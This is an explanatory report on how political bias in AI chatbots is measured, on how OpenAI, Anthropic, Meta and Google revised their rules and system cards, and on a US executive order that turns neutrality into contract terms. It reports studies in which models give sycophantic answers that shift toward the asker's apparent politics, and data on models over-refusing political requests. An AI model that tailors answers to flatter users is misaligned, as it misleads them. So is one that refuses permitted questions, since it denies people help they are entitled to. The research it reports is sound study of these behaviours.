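The oldest method is to give a model a quiz written for voters. The usual choice is the Political Compass Test, which *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as 62 statements on political, economic and cultural issues. The model picks from a fixed set of answers to each statement, and its answers place it on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that it places ChatGPT and its rivals in the left-libertarian quadrant.

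Chatbot users rarely ask a model to choose from a fixed set of answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that most had forced models to choose one of its answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing and the wording of the statements, and changed again when the models could reply at length.

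Later work suggests that the average lean is more stable than any single score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the test to eight open models in 300 set-ups and 14 languages, varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the language, the answer format and the phrasing of the instructions all significantly affected the score, so a single run of the test is poor evidence of a model's political lean.

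A separate problem is where a test places the political centre. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warned that political-orientation tests have their own calibration biases. If a quiz words its left-wing statements more attractively than its right-wing ones, an average voter will score left of centre, and so will an average model.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, avoided this by using elected politicians as the yardstick. Before the 2023 Swiss election, candidates filled in a questionnaire called Smartvote, and Barmettler gave 67 of its policy questions to 66 models. Each answer has a value: 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. A model's agreement with a party is

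agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference between their answers ÷ 100²).

A model that answers "yes" to a question gets 94 percent agreement with a politician who answered "rather yes" and zero with one who answered "no". All 66 models fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Chinese and Western models did not differ significantly.

Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no, and the lean to the left disappeared. On the questionnaire, eight of these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative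 proposals at almost the same rate, so its strongest tendency was to reject change, which a left-right scale cannot measure.

The referendum result rests on eight models and a cruder answer scale. Many of the votes took place years before the models were released, so their training data may have included the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular outcome 97.9 percent of the time, which few people could do before a vote. Even so, the study gives reason not to predict a model's practical advice from its quiz score.

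A fixed quiz is more useful for tracking change, because its faults stay the same. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reported on political quizzes given to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

### Comparison with opinion polls

Polls let researchers compare a model's answers with those of real people, rather than with a reference point invented by a quiz author. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to questions from high-quality American surveys, on subjects from abortion to automation, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They confirmed that some models tuned on human ratings leaned left. They also found that the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, such as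 widowed people and those over 65. The mismatch remained even when a model was told to answer as a member of a particular group.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, applied the method to six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question, they measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from that of Democrats and from that of Republicans. On a yes-or-no question, this distance is the gap between the percentages who say yes. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans say yes, and the model says yes 80 percent of the time, the gaps are 10 and 50 points, so the question counts as closer to the Democrats. A model that said yes 51 percent of the time would also count as closer to the Democrats, by 19 points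 to 21, so the number of questions closer to each party is a poor measure of how strongly a model leans.

Each of the six models was closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took 500 strongly partisan questions and added one sentence about who was asking:

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
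|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By the researchers' main measure of distance, the conservative's sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive's. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to the user's apparent views. When they asked the models to describe a person who poses such questions without an introduction, 94 percent of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred one 75 percent of the time. If this explanation is right, part of the left lean in earlier studies came from models adapting their answers to the academics who tested them.

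A model that leaned left and also tended to agree with its users would behave much the same way, since it would have little room to move left and plenty to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under ordinary test conditions. Still, their experiment rules out the idea that a model takes the same political position in every conversation.

### Ratings by readers

A third approach is to ask people how politically slanted answers seem to them. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the replies to Americans of both parties. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

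*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that readers judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and Musk's xAI had the second largest. The models of Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less slanted and of higher quality.

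Because Democrats and Republicans agree, the finding is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But readers can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, and Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. A survey of this size is also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

The Washington Post reused the questions in 2026 but replaced the thousands of readers with one reporter, who marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. It also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya, which the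 right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, was at 50 percent.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context when it discusses politics.

That objection turned out to matter a great deal. The writer of a LessWrong essay, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, first obtained results similar to the Post's with the Post's own instructions and then removed the constraints step by step. The last step dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left's answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans the right's. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

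| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics, but the word limit left little room for a second argument. The essay's writer suspects that the instruction "Do not give the essay a title" also had an effect, because "essay" suggests a piece that argues for one side. When this idea was tested, the measured effect was within the margin of error.

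Counting the arguments in an answer can also hide a slant, because a model may present both sides and then favour the left every time. The rerun therefore used two newer models to score the same answers for their overall leaning. On the questions that remained, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5 percent were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 was even-handed in 81.1 percent of its answers and centre-left in 15.8 percent. The rerun greatly reduced the Post's figure for GPT-5.5 but still found a lean.

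OpenAI uses a model as the rater for its own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
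- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing without a valid reason.

Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Because that percentage also counts answers to requests for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, it measures how rarely bias comes up in ordinary use, not how likely a user who asks about immigration is to get a slanted answer.

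OpenAI found that strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found far more movement towards conservatives. The two findings may be compatible, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from a starting point that already leaned left, whereas OpenAI measured how much bias the final answer contained.

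A developer that defines bias and writes both the questions and the grading instructions can considerably influence the result. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, complained that OpenAI had counted only its own five factors, and cited outside studies that still found overt bias in GPT-5. But OpenAI published its definitions, so critics can see what it left out.

### Paired requests

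Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to opposing requests on the same topic, which avoids having to judge where the political centre lies. For example, a tester asks for one essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. A grader then checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

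Anthropic tested six models for political even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The top four were too close to rank. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt telling them to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt, which may explain part of the Claude models' lead over GPT-5.

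Using Claude to grade Claude invites suspicion, but Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92 percent of individual judgments, more than the 85 percent agreement Anthropic saw with human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed mostly over Llama 4. Although both graders had the same written instructions, they differed on what counted as equal help. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed the pair for lack of substance.

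Phan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, think equal help is not enough. They paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to praise and criticise each. One grader scored how helpful the answers were. Another compared the tone of the paired answers, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unequal demands for proof. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular doctrines and movements.

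They also ran Anthropic's pairs on several models, four of which the Post had tested:

| Model | Left-only answers (Schaul) | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs (Phan and colleagues) | Symmetry of tone (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% |

Grok 4.3 gave fewer left-only answers than GPT-5.5 but did much worse on both paired measures. Gemini and GPT-5.5 differ widely in the Post's column but score nearly the same in the other two. A company could truthfully advertise the result from whichever column favored it.

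Paired scores measure how unequally a model treats the two sides but usually do not show which side it favored, which limits their use in testing the charge of left-wing bias. They also depend on how well the pairs are matched. Someone has to decide, for example, that Obama and Reagan are equivalent figures on the left and right, and a real difference between the two men will register as a slant in the model.

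The score can also depend on how a study treats refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analyse legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. In 22.3 percent of pairs, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced the model's measured bias. Whether to leave them out is a matter of judgment, because refusing to discuss one country's conduct may itself be the bias.

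### Whether a model can be neutral

Some of these conflicts come from faults in measurement. People on both sides of politics would agree that a 30-word limit should not affect whether ChatGPT is judged biased, and better tests can remove that effect. Other conflicts come from disagreement about what a fair model would do, which better measurement cannot settle. For example, the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the Post counted this towards its record of balance. The writer who reran the test excluded the question, arguing that most Republicans would reject conquest too.

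Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that any answer to a political question takes some position. They count a moderate view as a position, and argue that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger and that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. They also argue that no one could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They add that models learn from biased text and biased raters, and that because their output varies at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

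They use "impossible" to mean that perfect neutrality is out of reach. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse a question, offer related information instead of answering, present all the reasonable views, or give a view and label its slant. Across many conversations, a developer can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish the model's known biases. A market can approximate neutrality by offering models with different leanings.

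These approximations conflict with one another. Treating users alike means giving roughly the same answer to a question whatever the model knows about the person asking, while mirroring means fitting the answer to that person's politics. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested fail the first standard but partly meet the second. Setting out every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and refusing to answer is fair but useless to the person who asked.

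Accuracy can conflict with balance when the evidence favours one side. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so equal treatment could mean repeating misinformation. The Decoder similarly criticised the Post's method because some of the right-leaning positions the Post looked for contradict scientific consensus. The LessWrong essay gives tariffs as an example. There is ample evidence that they tend to do harm, and most Republicans cited it proudly before Trump, so a model that repeats the evidence can come to be seen as further "left" without changing its answer.

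This explains only part of the lean. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college and argued against the death penalty, and evidence alone cannot settle either question. Hall made this point about the death penalty, saying that people may agree on the basic facts but differ over which values matter most. A model can present both sides of such questions without saying anything false.

Developers can reduce measured slant without first resolving the philosophical questions Fisher and colleagues raise. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding it for symmetrical tone and for helpfulness. Its tone score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1, and its score on Anthropic's paired prompts from 82 to 98. Both rewards were needed because a model can earn the first by hedging everything and the second by flattering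 whichever side asks. Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness improved Claude's tone but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

Phan and colleagues still had to define balance for their training. They rewarded answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, both written by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They acknowledge that any skew in those samples would also skew the midpoint the model was trained toward, and that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position. The reply therefore answers anyone who treats impossibility as an excuse for doing nothing, but it leaves open the choice of how to measure balance. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall observes that technology executives effectively make that choice until better tools exist.

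### What the tests support about a left lean

The charge that leading models lean left is largely correct for their default answers to American political questions. Researchers have found the lean with questionnaires, polls and readers from both parties. The writer who set out to correct the Post also found a lean, though a weaker one. Its size varies considerably by model. In mid-2026, under fairly natural conditions, it was moderate in GPT-5.5 and slight in Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always presented both sides, even within the Post's word limit.

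The evidence is much weaker for the stronger charge that these models favor the left whatever the task. Most of the leading models give substantial help to both sides when asked, although their tone is often unequal. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, a single sentence from a self-described conservative was enough to move all six models' answers to the right of the midpoint between the parties. On Swiss referendums, models gave centrist answers instead of left-leaning ones. Nearly all the other tests used American issues and single questions, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or other countries' politics.

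The tests also do not show that developers introduced the lean deliberately. It appears in DeepSeek's models from China, in Grok, and in Gab's Arya, whose makers wanted the opposite. That pattern fits overlapping training text better than separate decisions by each company. Gemini's results suggest that a developer can reduce the lean even if it did not choose it. Critics can check whether a company has tried by comparing its models' default answers across releases.

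## How developers rewrote their rules and tests

The dated versions of developers' published rules are another way to check what companies tried to change. OpenAI has the longest record. It published its first Model Spec in May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, and a heavily revised version three weeks after his inauguration.

### OpenAI's Model Spec, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's default behaviours. So OpenAI had a written neutrality rule while Joe Biden was president. The same list included "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate".

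OpenAI applied its ban on persuasion even when a user was factually wrong. In one published example, a user suggests that the Earth is flat, the model mentions the scientific consensus that it is roughly a sphere, and the user insists. OpenAI's ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The company marked down a reply that called the claim a misconception. It specifically asked for comments on this principle because it raised the question of how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

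The February 2025 rewrite came with a new phrase, "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained it as the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. No idea was off limits for discussion if the model did not cause significant harm. The neutrality rule was now in a chapter called "Seek the truth together", and OpenAI's summary no longer mentioned encouraging fairness and kindness. The company kept narrower rules on the subject, including one that the October 2025 text refers to as "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". That rule limits what the model writes but does not require it to improve its users.

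By October 2025 OpenAI had spelled out the neutrality rule. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should give context without taking a stance, but it should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong. OpenAI considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

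Some of the examples in that version answer particular complaints. In one, a user asks for a yes or no on whether misgendering one person would be acceptable if it stopped a nuclear war. OpenAI accepts only "Yes" and marks down both "No" and an essay on how complex the question is. Gemini and Grok had drawn a viral complaint over similar questions in February 2024, so OpenAI very probably wrote this example in response to criticism of other companies' chatbots. In another example, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, and OpenAI marks down an answer that recommends critical reflection and activism. Conservatives had complained about this kind of lecturing for two years. The examples do not all serve one side, since the model should also, if asked, argue that Stalin was a good leader and write a critique of OpenAI.

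OpenAI has published short summaries of most revisions:

| Revision | Main changes, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version, with objectivity as a default |
| February 2025 | "Intellectual freedom"; a full list of the reasons for refusing a request |
| September 2025 | Rules for agents that take actions; clearer ranking of instructions; a new style of refusal |
| October 2025 | Users with delusions or mania; emotional reliance on the assistant |
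| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | Teenagers' relationships with the assistant; questions that rest on false premises |

The last four revisions came after Executive Order 14319, and OpenAI did not present any of them as a response to political bias. The September summary mentions "Seek the truth together", but in connection with the confidentiality of standing instructions and with suggestions from a public consultation. The summaries show little sign that the order changed what the Model Spec's writers worked on. Far more of the text is about agents, mental health and teenagers.

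### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta came closest to accepting the critics' diagnosis. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training text on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of requests on such topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok. Given how Musk had promoted Grok, choosing it for the comparison also sent a political signal.

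Seven months later Anthropic found that Llama 4 refused 9 percent of political requests, the highest rate of the six models it compared. Llama 4 also had the lowest score for even-handedness, although Meta had complained the most openly about slant. Anthropic is a competitor and used different questions, so the refusal rate it measured does not disprove the one Meta reported.

Google's public rules are much less detailed than OpenAI's. In the 2025 version of its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google aims to be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offence. The guidelines list kinds of output to avoid, such as threats to child safety and sexually explicit material, but don't list political slant. In 2024 Google also restricted Gemini's answers to questions about elections. Not answering avoids a slanted answer, but OpenAI's rules treat it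 as a kind of slant. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's comparison. A developer can evidently get balanced answers without publishing a detailed rule, but outsiders then can't tell whether a particular answer is what the company wanted.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to keep political opinions to itself by default unless asked, as most professionals who deal with the public do. The company also asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints. Most of this repeats a list it had published two months earlier with its test of political bias. Anthropic therefore wrote the principle into its constitution after the training and the test.

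### One rule from principle to release

Anthropic's November 2025 list on even-handedness sets out six ideals for Claude on the company's own platforms. One is that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Businesses that use Claude through Anthropic's API need not follow the list and may give Claude a viewpoint of their choosing.

The company then applies the rule in two ways. It writes the ideals into the system prompt, which it admits is not foolproof. It also uses what it calls character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to a set of written traits. One trait is that Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". If a user asks whether to ban handguns, for example, an answer that lets a reader guess the writer's party should receive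 a lower reward than one that doesn't, and over many such comparisons the model shifts towards the second kind. Another trait is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints.

Anthropic has reported a political bias assessment for each model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. People did the first assessments by hand, but a test as large as the one in November 2025 would have been too much work to do that way. The company looked for a "happy medium between comprehensiveness and achievability" when choosing what to measure, so it partly fitted the test to what models could pass.

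The public record does not show how test results affect the decision to release a model. In its account, Anthropic does not give a minimum score for release, state how heavily it weighted the political traits against all the others in training, or describe any case in which it sent a model back for more work after a poor result.

OpenAI wrote a reference answer for each question in its political test to illustrate the Model Spec's standard of objectivity, then used those answers to refine the grading model's instructions. It intended the evaluation for training as well as testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company teaches models the Model Spec through a large and varied set of worked examples. OpenAI's account of the political test does not specify a score that would delay a release.

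OpenAI does have such gates for other risks. Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyberattack capability under its Preparedness Framework, which therefore required safeguards even for use by OpenAI's own staff. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. The difference is partly one of stakes, since a slanted essay on taxes does less damage than an automated cyberattack. But a gate also requires a number that people inside the company can defend, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

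Critics have questioned whether OpenAI's test measures the right thing. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argued that the company never defined bias, and that its criteria were really about stopping certain behaviours, such as speaking as if ChatGPT had political opinions of its own. OpenAI does call the five faults it tests for an operational definition. Factual error is not one of them, which is odd for a test that the company links to a principle called "Seek the truth together", but OpenAI tests for it separately.

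### Over-refusal, competition and appeasement

Developers had reasons unrelated to politics to loosen their models' refusals. Users disliked being turned away, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were working on over-refusal before Trump won the election. Anthropic advertised fewer unnecessary refusals when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. In May 2024, OpenAI said its model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods are popular, even though the two answers may contain much the same information. Another of its examples was a security company that needs fake phishing emails to train its filters.

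Competition pushed in the same direction. OpenAI said in its October 2025 Model Spec that it gives businesses wide latitude because those that restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which competed with Grok 4, a chatbot that refused almost none of the political requests in Anthropic's test.

Over-refusal explains why developers loosened their rules better than it explains the language they put around them. Developers could have let a model answer a shopkeeper's question about theft without writing a chapter on intellectual freedom or publishing a bias score.

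Critics of the February 2025 rewrite suspected that OpenAI was trying to please the new administration. Both the timing and the Model Spec give grounds for the suspicion. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm, which gives the company a reason to pay attention to who governs.

OpenAI denied the charge and attributed the change to a long-held belief in giving users more control. It also cited comments on the first version, lessons from use, and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. The record supports much of this, since OpenAI's written commitment to neutrality dates from 2023.

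In the week before the inauguration, OpenAI removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American AI industry. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), a spokesperson said that the company was streamlining the paper and that the Model Spec still stressed objectivity. The removal is hard to explain as simple appeasement, because a company eager to please incoming conservatives would have had good reason to keep the phrase. A fear of being held to it could explain the change.

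Anthropic faced a similar question when it published its test. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, presented the announcement in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke" AI. Anthropic says the training began in early 2024, but only the company can confirm that date. Gemini's pictures caused an uproar around then, so the training may predate pressure from Trump's government but not the fight over model values. The bias assessments are publicly known to have started nine months before the announcement. In November 2025, Anthropic added automation and a comparison with rivals, and released the test for anyone to use.

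OpenAI may have begun work on its political test before Trump signed the executive order or because of it. In October 2025, the company described the test as the result of months of work that built on an update in July, the month Trump signed the order.

Politics seems to have affected what OpenAI and Anthropic published and measured more than it affected the basic rule they gave their models, which was already to avoid taking sides. The main exception at OpenAI is the default on fairness and kindness, which lost its prominent place in February 2025. Reducing over-refusal doesn't require dropping a preference for kindness, although a rule to encourage virtues can easily produce the lectures that users of all parties disliked. The political explanation is stronger at Meta, because the company said its models had erred to the left and measured its progress against Musk's chatbot.

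### Political bias in the system cards

If political work displaced other safety work, there should be signs of it in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after the poem about Trump. The card had sections on harmful content, harms to social groups, disinformation, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity, but none headed "political bias".

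Anthropic's cards now include one. The contents list of a 2026 card from Anthropic has "Political bias and even-handedness" as a heading of its own, and its page numbers give a rough idea of the space each subject received:

| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack capability | 6 |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | 5 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 4 |
| Child safety | 3 |
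| Political bias and even-handedness | 2 |
| Stereotypes about social groups | 2 |
| Election integrity | 2 |

Page counts are a crude measure of effort, since a two-page result may take a week or a year to produce. The list is more useful for showing which tests Anthropic kept. One is the stereotype test, which uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions that check whether a model falls back on prejudice about a group when it lacks information. This test reflects the older idea of AI bias, which conservatives often regard as the source of "woke" models. Anthropic gave it about as much space as political even-handedness and put it directly afterwards, so the new concern had not replaced the older one.

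The September 2026 cards emphasize other subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names biology and cybersecurity as high-risk fields that Fable's extra safeguards cover. OpenAI opened the Astra card with the seven points it considered most important for safety. They cover subjects such as cyberattacks, attempts to break the safeguards, alignment and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not political bias. The seventh point includes over-refusal. The company also reported that Astra was less likely to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", treating the old complaint about preachy chatbots as an ordinary measure of quality rather than a partisan issue.

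Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed the staff numbers or computing costs for its political test, so outsiders can't calculate how much staff time and computing the work took from other projects. OpenAI says that dozens of people have written text for the Model Spec, but that covers the whole document. The scale of the tests suggests that they used modest resources. OpenAI's political test has about 500 questions, while the company ran Astra through more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to estimate how often the model would misbehave. OpenAI also monitors every outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

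The Astra card describes an example of effort redirected for a reason other than politics. After a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing and later paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. It also built a new test to see whether a model would attack systems outside its assigned task. OpenAI and Anthropic have described nothing comparable for political bias. Most likely, both companies added political testing to their existing safety work and displaced little, if any, of that work. Meta and Google have published too little to support the same conclusion about them.

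The political fights may also have improved the rules. Before 2024, a user who got a strange refusal from ChatGPT could not look up whether OpenAI intended it. The company now argues that publishing how its models should behave helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In March 2026 it released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. Published rules also let outsiders check a company against its own standard, as *SpecEval* did.

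The February 2025 rewrite used political language, but it also made the rules on dangerous requests easier to find. OpenAI aimed to list every reason a model should refuse a request. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed outside review, describes the result as three specifications in one: a ranking of whose instructions count, a set of safety rules, and a set of rules for doing the job well. That division, like the separate Preparedness Framework, limits how much else a change to a political default can affect.

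Politics only partly explains why developers rewrote their rules. OpenAI attributes its revisions to public comments, problems found in testing, and new products. Its models' growing ability to act on their own would also have required clearer rules under any government.

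## How a purchasing rule turns a political demand into contract terms

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own rules on political neutrality and can rewrite them whenever they like, but when they sell a model to the US government, they also have to accept the government's terms. In Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to put a demand about model values into those terms. Over the next 15 months, officials turned the demand into a budget office memo, three versions of a contract clause and a set of Pentagon templates. The final clause requires much less of vendors than the order did, but it leaves the government free to test models for ideology and stop using them at any time.

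### The order and its two principles

In the order's preamble, Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a threat to reliable AI and offered Gemini's pictures of historical figures as an example. The part that binds agencies is drier. They may buy only large language models (LLMs) that developers have built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles. The Federal Register gives the wording:

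- Truth-seeking: LLMs must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and they must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
- Ideological neutrality: LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

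The exception at the end allows for disclosure. Trump instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to let vendors disclose ideological judgments through a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or similar documents. He also told OMB to account for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors comply in different ways. A developer that tells its model to prefer one school of economics can therefore comply with the sentence about encoding by publishing that instruction. It might still violate the sentence about manipulating responses, because the order includes no test for distinguishing disclosed encoding from manipulation.

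The word "intentionally" narrows the order further, because it excludes a slant that a model learns from its training text. The ban applies much more clearly to a deliberate instruction, such as Google's rule about showing a range of people, than to the slant conservatives most often complain about.

Agencies also had to write a penalty into each contract. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor still does not comply after a reasonable period to fix the fault, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

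### What the budget office asked vendors to hand over

The order gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that "woke" appears only in the order's title and that the rest reads like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts.

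Under the memo, compliance is mostly a matter of paperwork. An agency has to obtain enough information to judge whether a model follows the principles, and it must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
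- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Large developers commonly produce the first three for their other customers anyway. An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that chatbots open to the public may be such a case. The further items include:

- training decisions that affect how factual the outputs are;
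- system prompts, especially instructions for questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation;
- the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict;
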